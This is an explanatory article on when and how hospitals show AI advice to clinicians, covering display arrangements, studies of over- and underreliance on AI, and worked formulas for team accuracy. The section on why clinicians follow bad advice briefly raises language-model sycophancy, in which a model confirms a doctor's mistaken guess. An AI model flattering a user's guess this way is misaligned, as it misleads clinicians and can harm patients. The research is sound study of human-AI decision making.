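# When clinicians should see AI advice: choosing the cases, the moment and the amount

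## What a clinician can be shown, and why the choice matters

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information about a particular patient while they decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence, in which a model learns patterns from past images or records and then produces an output for a new patient. AI advice is any such output that could change a clinician's decision, such as a label, a risk score, a marked region on an image, a list of possible diagnoses or a critique of what the clinician has written. A hospital that installs one of these tools also needs a display policy, a rule for when the clinician sees the advice, in which cases and in how much detail. If nobody writes one, the software's default settings become the policy.

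### One X-ray, four arrangements

An invented case shows how much difference the policy can make. A 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with a three-week cough. The doctor on duty orders a chest X-ray and reads it herself, since no radiologist is available until morning. The X-ray shows a faint shadow in the upper left lung, partly behind the collarbone. The shadow could be an early tumour or just a rib overlapping a blood vessel, and finding out would take a CT scan. Without the AI's advice, this doctor would call the X-ray normal. The department's AI tool searches chest X-rays for nodules (small round spots, some of which are cancer), and on this one it would draw a box around the shadow and give a probability of 0.8.

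Suppose the department has switched the tool off. The doctor reports a normal film and the man goes home. He avoids a needless scan if the shadow is an overlap, but his diagnosis is delayed by months if it is a tumour. Her reading is her unaided judgment, which is what a clinician decides without seeing the AI advice. It is the baseline for judging every other arrangement.

In an arrangement known as AI-first, the box is already on the screen when the film opens. She looks at the upper left lung first, sees the shadow and orders the CT, which is a gain if the shadow is a tumour. But suppose the right side also has a small area of collapsed lung, which the tool was not designed to find. She may pay less attention to that side than she would have without the box. Neither she nor anyone else can now know what she would have concluded alone.

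In a clinician-first arrangement, the clinician reads the film and records her answer, say "normal", before she sees the box the AI has drawn around a shadow. She then looks at the shadow again and either changes her report or keeps it. Because the hospital has a record of her unaided judgment, it can check later whether the advice helped. However, she has to look at every film twice, and she may defend the answer she has already recorded. Making her answer first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes a clinician think before relying on advice.

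The department could instead show the box only when the doctor and the tool disagree. After she records "normal", the software compares her entry with the tool's output and shows the box because they differ. Had the tool also found nothing, she would have moved on to the next patient without seeing it. This saves time on the many films where doctor and tool agree, but gives no protection where both have missed the same thing. She will also soon learn that no box means the tool agrees, so its absence is a kind of advice too. When the box does appear, she has to spend extra time and effort reasoning about a recommendation that contradicts her first judgment. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) calls this a reconciliation cost and warns that people who face too much of it may start to disregard the advice altogether.

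Radiology has long had names for some of these choices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of software that marks suspicious regions on images. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes "second reader" use, where the marks appear straight after a conventional reading, from "concurrent" use, where they are available at any time during the reading.

### Cases, moment and amount

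The four arrangements differ in which cases come with advice and when it arrives. A display policy must also specify how much the clinician sees.

Choosing the cases means deciding whether a patient's doctor should get advice at all. The usual practice is to show it for every patient. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes instead that an algorithm advise only when the advice is likely to help the particular person deciding. Selective display means showing advice in some cases and withholding it in others by a stated rule. The "only if they disagree" arrangement is one such rule. Others could depend on the type of patient, the model's confidence, or who is reading.

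A clinician can see AI advice before she studies the case, while she studies it (concurrent advice), or after she has recorded a judgment. She can also be left to choose when to see it. In a framework described in UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence*, Tad Brunyé, Stephen Mitroff and Joann Elmore ask whether information should appear immediately, after an initial review, or through a switch that the physician turns on and off.

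As for the amount, the tool in the invented case could show only a box. It could add the probability of 0.8, a sentence on why the shadow looks suspicious, or three similar films with their eventual diagnoses. It could also leave out any verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) contrasts recommendation-driven support, which proposes an answer, with information-driven support, which organises the evidence so that the clinician can test her own hypotheses. Small details may also matter, since the FDA's guidance on image-marking software lists the size, shape and number of the marks among the factors that can affect a reader's performance.

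These choices constrain each other. For instance, the AI can't show a critique of the doctor's reasoning until the doctor has recorded that reasoning.

### What the tools produce

An image classifier computes a score for each finding it has learned to recognise in an image, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a frame from an endoscope. A threshold then turns the score into a label or a mark. In a companion guidance, the FDA sorts such software by its output. Computer-assisted detection (CADe) directs attention to a region and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) also gives an assessment, such as the probability that a nodule is malignant, or the name or stage of a disease. Triage software reduces or removes some part of the care that a clinician now provides. When it works by reordering the queue, it may display no text, but the clinician can still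 infer something from a film's move to the top.

A risk score uses the patient's record instead of an image. One example in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A doctor can judge a box on an X-ray for herself by looking inside it, but she has nothing comparable to look at for a risk of 12%, so she has to check the inputs or trust the number.

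Some models recommend treatments as well as making predictions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model compares the patient with similar past patients to estimate the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve combinations of fluid management and drugs that raise blood pressure. It then recommends the combination with the lowest estimated risk.

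A clinician can describe a patient to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and get back a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons, suggestions for tests, or comments on her own plan. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians on emergency triage scenarios and clinical cases. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken it. Language models make a display policy harder to enforce because the clinician can ask anything at any time, and the answer depends partly on what she typed.

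Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of any tool that gives a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in patients who have the condition, and specificity is the probability of a negative result in patients who do not. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a nodule, it marks 18 of those 20 and misses 2. It also marks 98 of the 980 films without a nodule. Fewer than one in six of its 116 marks is therefore right, while only 2 of the 884 unmarked films have a nodule.

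The tool is 90% accurate overall. Software that never marked anything would be 98% accurate on the same films but useless, because it would miss every nodule. This is one reason not to rely on accuracy alone. Lowering the tool's threshold catches more nodules but produces more false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold also decides how often the clinician is interrupted unnecessarily.

### Relying too much and too little

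Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong. A doctor over-relies if she orders a CT because of the box when the shadow is only a rib crossing a vessel. Training does not fully prevent this. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes radiologists, emergency physicians and internal medicine physicians who were susceptible to incorrect advice on chest X-rays. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a video trial on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, in which examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions.

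Both terms describe outcomes. One mechanism behind the first is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. It can lead a doctor to act on a false mark or to overlook something because the tool didn't mark it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that the risk rises under time pressure and heavy workload, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy such tools. It also describes automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant when a system is highly reliable. A better tool may therefore make fewer errors, but each remaining error may be less likely to be caught.

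Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments toward it. The anchor is the tool's answer when the box is on screen from the start, and the doctor's own "normal" when she reads the film first, which makes underreliance on the tool the likelier mistake. Her answer can also anchor the AI. If she tells a language model that she thinks the film is normal and then asks for its opinion, her answer is part of the text the model works from. Changing the order therefore replaces one anchor with another, and which order does less harm for a given task is an empirical question.

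### Why the tool's accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose the emergency doctor reads 100 difficult films. Alone, she gets 85 right, and the tool alone gets 90 right. Both are right on 78 films, only the doctor on 7, only the tool on 12, and neither on 3. Assume that she keeps her answer wherever the two agree. The tool's accuracy stays at 90%, but her final score depends on when she follows it. She gets 90 right if she always follows the tool and 85 if she always ignores it. If she gives way exactly when the tool is right, she gets 97. If she gives way exactly when it is wrong, she gets 78, which is 7 fewer than she gets alone.

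Which films the tool gets wrong also matters. A rival tool could also be right on 90 films but tend to be wrong on the same films as the doctor. Both might be right on 84, only the doctor on 1 and only the tool on 6, with both wrong on 9. Perfect use of this tool would bring her to 91, though its specification sheet would show the same accuracy as the first tool's.

Two rates describe how a clinician responds to the AI's advice when only one of them is right. The correction rate is the share of cases she gets right after seeing the advice, among those where she alone would be wrong and the AI is right. The misled rate is the share she gets wrong after seeing the advice, among those where she alone would be right and the AI is wrong. With the original tool, the correction rate is calculated over 12 films and the misled rate over 7. A display policy works largely by changing these two rates.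 A short formula gives the joint accuracy from the two rates and the overlap in errors.

Clinicians using an AI tool can score lower or higher than the tool does alone, so its accuracy alone doesn't predict their results. *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses* (Barney) describes a 2024 experiment with written cases in which 50 doctors were split into two groups. Those with ChatGPT Plus scored 76.3% and those without it scored 73.7%, while the chatbot alone scored above 92%. In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues ran a sepsis experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, also using written cases. Always following the model's single recommendation would have given the optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, a difference that was not statistically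 significant.

A hospital therefore needs to study the clinician, the AI and the procedure that connects them as a joint system, assessed by the decisions they produce together. This means having clinicians decide comparable cases with and without the advice, under the arrangement the hospital intends to use, and scoring their final decisions. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), ten principles from an international forum of device regulators, calls for assessing "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". However, the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* found that most published studies had only compared clinicians with AI tools, without considering how the clinicians interacted with them.

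The best a joint system can achieve is complementarity, where it does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used this as its test of human-AI teams. The standard is demanding, and a hospital may reasonably accept less, such as a system that does better than its unaided doctors but not better than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a particular task, set of cases and interaction protocol. A result from an AI-first protocol may therefore not hold under a clinician-first one, even with the same doctor and software. The same paper points out that the joint answer can differ from both original answers. A physician who sees a recommendation for a large volume of fluid may settle on a moderate volume that neither she nor the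 model would have chosen separately.

### The order of the decisions

A hospital first needs to measure where its clinicians and its tool make mistakes, and how often each corrects the other's, so that it can choose cases sensibly. It chooses the cases next, because the moment and the amount matter only where the advice is shown. It chooses the moment before the amount because the moment determines what the advice can respond to. The hospital then needs a procedure for disagreements that remain after the clinician has seen the advice, including who is responsible for the final decision. After that, it can adjust the policy for trainees and experts and set aside some work to be done without AI advice so that people keep their skills. Finally, it tests all of these choices together in the clinic, and it continues monitoring for as long as the tool is in use, because a software update or a change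 in the patients can undo any of them.

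## How AI advice corrects and misleads skilled clinicians

Hospital records rarely show how often wrong advice changes a clinician's mind, so researchers take cases with known answers, decide in advance which clinicians will see a wrong suggestion, and compare the decisions. This works well for measuring overreliance, but underreliance is harder to isolate because a doctor who does worse than her tool may have rejected its advice or never obtained it.

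### Advice with planted errors

The experiment closest to how doctors now use chatbots ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, or ignore them and use their ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

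The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of the errors. Only three of the flawed group's six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include physicians who never read the errors.

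However, the trial had no group working without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the help that the group given flawed advice missed in those cases. If the same physicians would have scored 80% unaided, for instance, the unaltered advice added about 5 points and the flawed advice took away about 7. The trial also can't be used to calculate a misled rate, because it doesn't show which cases each physician would have got right alone.

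Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure a baseline. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they showed written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then considered pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) and judged how likely each was to be the cause. They did two cases without AI and six with predictions from a diagnostic model. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a version with a systematic bias, meaning its errors followed a consistent pattern.

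Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Standard predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3, so the harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit from a standard one. At these rates, the overall benefit would disappear once about one patient in five got a biased prediction. A tool can easily reach that share if it performs badly for a group that makes up much of the ward, such as older patients.

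About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, an image indicating what the model had relied on. This could in principle help them notice when a prediction rested on an irrelevant part of the X-ray. Biased predictions still lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point improvement over predictions without explanations could easily have been due to chance.

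Neither group of participants got any feedback during the experiment. Doctors in a hospital find out what happens to at least some of their patients, which might teach them when a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility on 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. The disease, the drug and the AI were all invented. Each physician saw 60 patients one after another. The screen showed whether the AI had classified the patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The physician chose whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification did not predict who would benefit. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

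The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second.

Their own treatment choices help to explain why they did not learn from the outcomes that the label was wrong. At those rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A doctor who kept track of who got better would think the label was right. To discover the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients under each label, and a busy doctor seldom has reason to do that.

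In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" group and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history to consult, and probably assumed that somebody had validated the classification. Still, their ratings of the drug are harder to defend than their decisions to give it, because someone can reasonably follow a protocol and yet notice that the results don't support it. The labels must explain the gap between the two ratings, but they may not explain why the physicians believed a useless drug worked at all. No group treated unlabelled patients, and people often overrate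 a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

All these experiments made wrong advice far more common than any hospital would tolerate. It appeared in half of the cases for the group given flawed advice in Qazi's study and in half of Jabbour's cases with AI. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion, and a hospital would need to combine them with its own tool's error rate to estimate the harm. That estimate would still be rough, because participants who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious, whereas clinicians who have used a reliable tool for a year may have stopped checking it.

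### Whether the harm is special to machines

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of believing it came from an AI. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less practice at it. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays using a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

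The label made no significant difference to how accurately the participants diagnosed the X-rays, but the correctness of the advice made a large difference. Radiologists performed 40.1% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians performed 37.5% better. Individuals varied widely in how they responded to wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while another 28% rejected all the wrong advice they saw. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%.

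Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but this did not reduce its effect on their diagnoses.

This study had no unaided group either, so some of the participants who failed on both wrongly advised X-rays might have failed anyway. A non-significant difference between the labels also does not prove that they have the same effect. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors defer to computers in a way they would never defer to a colleague. Much of the advice's influence seems to come from giving doctors a ready answer, whoever wrote it.

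Software differs from a colleague in how and when it gives advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after a first look at the case and can then discuss the advice. A tool can show a diagnosis for every patient before the doctor has formed any view, with no discussion and often no sign of uncertainty. A single model can also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while individual colleagues make different mistakes. Hospitals can decide how their software delivers advice, though nobody can regulate what doctors tell each other informally.

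### Good advice that goes unused

In the experiment with 50 doctors and ChatGPT Plus described earlier, the doctors gained almost nothing from a chatbot that scored far higher than they did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which ran in late 2023, when ChatGPT Plus used GPT-4. The participants were 26 fully qualified specialists and 24 doctors still in training, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and one group could also use the chatbot but received no training in it.

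For each case, graders gave points for every part of a doctor's answer: three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The scores are therefore not rates of correct diagnosis. After adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the chatbot may have helped a little or done slight harm. GPT-4 alone scored much higher, but its score is based on 18 answers, three for each of the six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined. In the formal comparison with the doctors who lacked it, GPT-4 alone led by 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

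The trial doesn't establish that doctors ignored good advice, although many accounts treat this gap as proof that they did. Some participants may have typed in a narrow question and got a weaker answer than the researchers' full prompt produced. Goh and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, although they did not test it. Other participants may have read a good answer and kept their own. Thoroughness may also explain part of the gap, since the scoring rewarded every relevant finding and a model can list these in seconds, while the doctors with GPT-4 took almost nine minutes over a typical case. All the surviving transcripts confirm that the doctors in that group used the chatbot, but we can't tell from the scores which of these things happened.

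If the doctors prompted the model poorly, a hospital should have its software send the whole case to the model with a tested prompt, so that the answer doesn't depend on what the doctor types. If the doctors saw the right answer and dismissed it, a better prompt would change little, and the hospital should examine when and how the answer appears.

The same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a more encouraging result. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through five written cases that asked them to decide how to manage a patient's care. The questions were open-ended and had no single right answer, so a panel of experts agreed on how to score the responses. Doctors who used GPT-4, the same model as before, scored 6.5 points higher than those who did not (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer on each case,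 according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also did about as well as GPT-4 alone. This falls short of complementarity because the doctors added nothing measurable to the model's own performance, but they did keep its advantage, which the doctors in the diagnostic trial had lost.

One possible reason is that a doctor can add a useful suggestion from the model, such as an extra blood test, to a management plan without giving up anything she has already written. With a final diagnosis, however, she has to choose between her answer and the model's. This is a guess, and *Calibrated Reliance* lists differences in the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction as other possible reasons.

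Image studies provide better evidence of dismissal because researchers know exactly what advice each clinician saw. In the endoscopy trial described earlier, examiners disregarded correct guidance in about 16% of decisions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on the AI overall and mostly trusted themselves. Skilled clinicians therefore do not all over-trust AI, and the balance between over-trust and dismissal can differ between specialties and tasks.

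Most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. A trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes written by physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the physicians' history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. That seems right, but the notes would look much the same if the physicians had ignored the assessments. And because it would be unethical to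 plant errors in advice about real patients, a trial like this provides little evidence of how the physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

### Why clinicians follow bad advice and pass over good advice

The experiments record the advice and the decision, but how clinicians got from one to the other is mostly inferred. Four explanations recur, and more than one can apply to the same decision.

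Anchoring affects how a clinician interprets what she sees. If the word "pneumonia" appears beside an X-ray, she starts from that diagnosis and looks for signs of it, so an ambiguous shadow counts in its favour. Gaube and colleagues suggest anchoring as one reason their participants tended to agree with the advice. It would also explain why, in research that *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes, physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. With a language model, the doctor's own mistaken guess could anchor the model, and its confident reply would then look like independent confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* raises this possibility and proposes safeguards, but does not test them.

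When AI advice leads clinicians to search less, they don't gather the evidence that would have exposed its mistake. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice seriously misled clinicians on two X-rays where the abnormality lay in a place readers often miss, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Someone who already has a plausible diagnosis has little reason to look there. This explanation draws on aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or consider all the information they have. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, they went on to give patients unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

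If reduced search is part of the problem, prompting physicians to look again should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw cues about the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so they were evidently able to catch some of the errors. But the cues also indicated which recommendations to distrust, so more careful reading can't explain the whole gain.

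Clinicians who doubt their own judgment may sense that something is wrong and follow the advice anyway. Gaube's participants felt less confident about their wrong diagnoses than about their right ones. In the vignette study that cites Küper's work, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. A clinician who suspects an error has to decide whether to trust her suspicion over the tool's answer, and the less she knows about the problem, the weaker her case for overruling the tool. This fits the greater susceptibility to wrong advice among the non-radiologists in Gaube's experiment and among Vinas's physicians, who faced a disease none of them had heard of. Deferring is not always a mistake, and some argue that whether a physician should defer, scrutinize or collaborate depends on whether the physician or the tool performs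 better at the task.

Clinicians do not reliably doubt their decisions when AI advice is wrong. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small study of general practitioners using a fictitious AI, found that wrong advice did not change their confidence in their decisions.

A hospital can't tell whether a tool is misleading its staff by asking them whether they trust it. Gaube's radiologists thought less of advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but it misled them just as much. In the first of Vinas's experiments, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system predicted how often they gave the drug. Staff who say they are sceptical may still follow the tool's mistakes, so the hospital would need to examine their decisions.

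Clinicians also dismiss good advice for more ordinary reasons. People often give advice less weight than their own opinion when they are free to choose, as Gaube and colleagues note from earlier psychological research. A clinician knows how she reached her own answer but may see only the tool's conclusion. Experience with the tool can then make her less receptive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others who lost trust in a system after seeing it make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. On the 1,000 X-rays described in the first section, fewer than one in six of the tool's marks pointed to a real nodule. A doctor who has just checked five marks and found nothing has good reason to expect nothing at the sixth, even though it may be a real nodule.

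## Measuring the clinician, the AI and the two together

To predict what a display policy will do, a hospital needs a set of past cases for which it knows the right answer. For each case it records what the clinician decides alone, what the AI produces, and what the clinician decides after seeing the AI's output.

### Four groups of cases

Every case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the clinician alone and the AI alone get it right. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the split might be:

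| Group | Cases | Possible effect of showing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | None (assumed) |
| Only the AI right | 160 | The clinician may correct her error |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | The advice may mislead her |
| Both wrong | 40 | None (assumed) |

The clinician alone gets 800 right (740 + 60), and the AI alone gets 900 right (740 + 160).

The advice can raise her score only in the 160 cases where she is wrong and the AI is right, so the correction rate applies to those. It can lower her score only in the 60 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, where the misled rate applies. The change in her score is therefore:

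gain = (only-AI-right cases × correction rate) − (only-clinician-right cases × misled rate)

If both rates are 50%, she corrects 80 errors and makes 30 new ones. The gain is 50 cases, so the team gets 850 right, which is better than her 800 but worse than the AI's 900.

The formula assumes that the other two groups do not change. This is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, where a tool that agrees with the clinician gives her no reason to switch, but less safe when there are many possible answers. She and the AI may be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement may lead her to recheck the patient's record and find the right diagnosis. She might also abandon a right answer because the AI supports it with a poor explanation. A hospital should count these changes too, and add them to the gain if there are more than a few.

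### What it takes to beat the AI

Complementarity requires the team to get more than 900 right. The AI alone gets the 160 right and the 60 wrong, so the team beats it only if the clinician keeps more answers right among the 60 than she leaves wrong among the 160. At a misled rate of 50%, she keeps 30 right answers, so she must leave fewer than 30 of the 160 wrong, which takes a correction rate above 81.25%. Even if wrong advice never misled her, she would need a correction rate above 62.5%.

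Suppose she can't tell good advice from bad, so she follows the tool in the same share of disagreements whether it is right or wrong. If she follows it half the time, the team gets 850 right, and if she follows it 90% of the time, the team gets 890. Trusting the tool more would keep raising the score, but never above 900. A hospital can therefore improve on its unaided doctors by getting them to follow a good tool more often, but to achieve complementarity it has to help them recognise which advice is wrong.

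This gets harder as the AI improves. The next table compares the first AI with a stronger one that gets 970 of the 1,000 cases right, while the clinician still gets 800 right.

| | First AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 784 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 186 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 14 |
| AI alone | 900 | 970 |
| Team, with both rates at 50% | 850 | 885 |
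| Team, if she always chose correctly between the two answers | 960 | 986 |
| Correction rate needed to beat the AI, with the misled rate at 50% | 81.25% | 95.7% |

The stronger AI raises the clinician's score by 85 cases, compared with 50 for the weaker one. But the team now scores 85 cases below the AI alone, compared with 50 below before. The most she could add to the AI's score by choosing between their answers has dropped from 60 cases to 16, because her skill is the same and the stronger AI makes fewer errors for her to catch. That maximum also depends on how much her errors overlap with the AI's. A clinician who was right on all 30 of the stronger AI's errors could add 30 cases.

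### Measuring the two rates

A trial that compares clinicians using the AI with clinicians working without it measures the overall gain. To calculate the two rates, researchers also need to know what each clinician would have decided alone on the same case. They can ask the clinician for an answer before showing the advice, or have the clinician read the case twice, some weeks apart, once with the AI and once without.

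In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, up to ten difficult written cases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses for each. One group had no AI. The other group answered first, then saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and could revise. An answer counted as right if it included the correct diagnosis. The group without AI scored 37.2%, the group with AI scored 57.5% on its final answers, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

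In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these (47.8%). In the other 93, they did not include the right diagnosis even though it was on the screen. This is direct evidence of good advice going unused, which Goh and colleagues' first trial with GPT-4 could not provide.

Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first (1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was right too. If so, the true misled rate is higher than 1.5%.

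The formula fits these results quite well. The percentages imply about 272 answers in the AI group. The formula gives 69 + 85 − 1 = 153 right answers, or 56%, close to the reported 57.5%.

Comparing people's answers before and after they see advice can overstate what the AI adds. Participants in the AI group got only 25.4% right before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Chance may explain some of this difference, but people who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first answer, and some of their later corrections would then only make up for that. The AI group improved by 32 points on its first answers but ended only 20 points ahead of the other group, and the 20-point figure is the fairer estimate of what the AI added. A hospital that records answers before showing advice should therefore also have some clinicians work through the cases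 without advice.

Reading each case twice avoids this, but clinicians don't always give the same answer to the same case, so some of the apparent corrections and errors would have happened without the AI. Having a few clinicians read the cases twice without any advice would show how many.

### AI alone against physicians in 2026

Several prominent studies in 2026 compared physicians with an AI working alone. The best known of them tested MIRA, an AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps itself instead of answering a single question. Its developers rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases inside a simulated hospital record system (TU Dresden, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, 2026). MIRA questioned a virtual patient, whose answers came from the documented history, then ordered tests and prescribed treatment, choosing from over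 85,000 possible actions. Physicians worked through cases with the same tools.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which summarises the MIRA study and several others, reports that MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases and the physicians 78.1%. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the physicians 38.3%. It ran on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that both were already outdated when *Nature* published the results.

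A hospital can't work out from these scores how much physicians could add to MIRA. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would give 87.8% if the physicians were wrong on every case that MIRA got wrong, and 100% if they were right on all of those cases. Either is consistent with the two averages. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) had the same limitation when it compared another AI agent with the physicians from the MIRA study. Nobody had published which cases the physicians read, so the comparison had to use averages, adjusted for the mix of diseases.

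*Toward a test* lists similar results on other tasks. Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science*, gave OpenAI's o1 the written records of 76 real emergency patients and asked it for a second opinion. At triage, the model gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. In a *Nature* study by Liévin and colleagues, a specially trained version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash managed patients played by actors over several visits. Graders judged 95% of its first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of those by primary care physicians.

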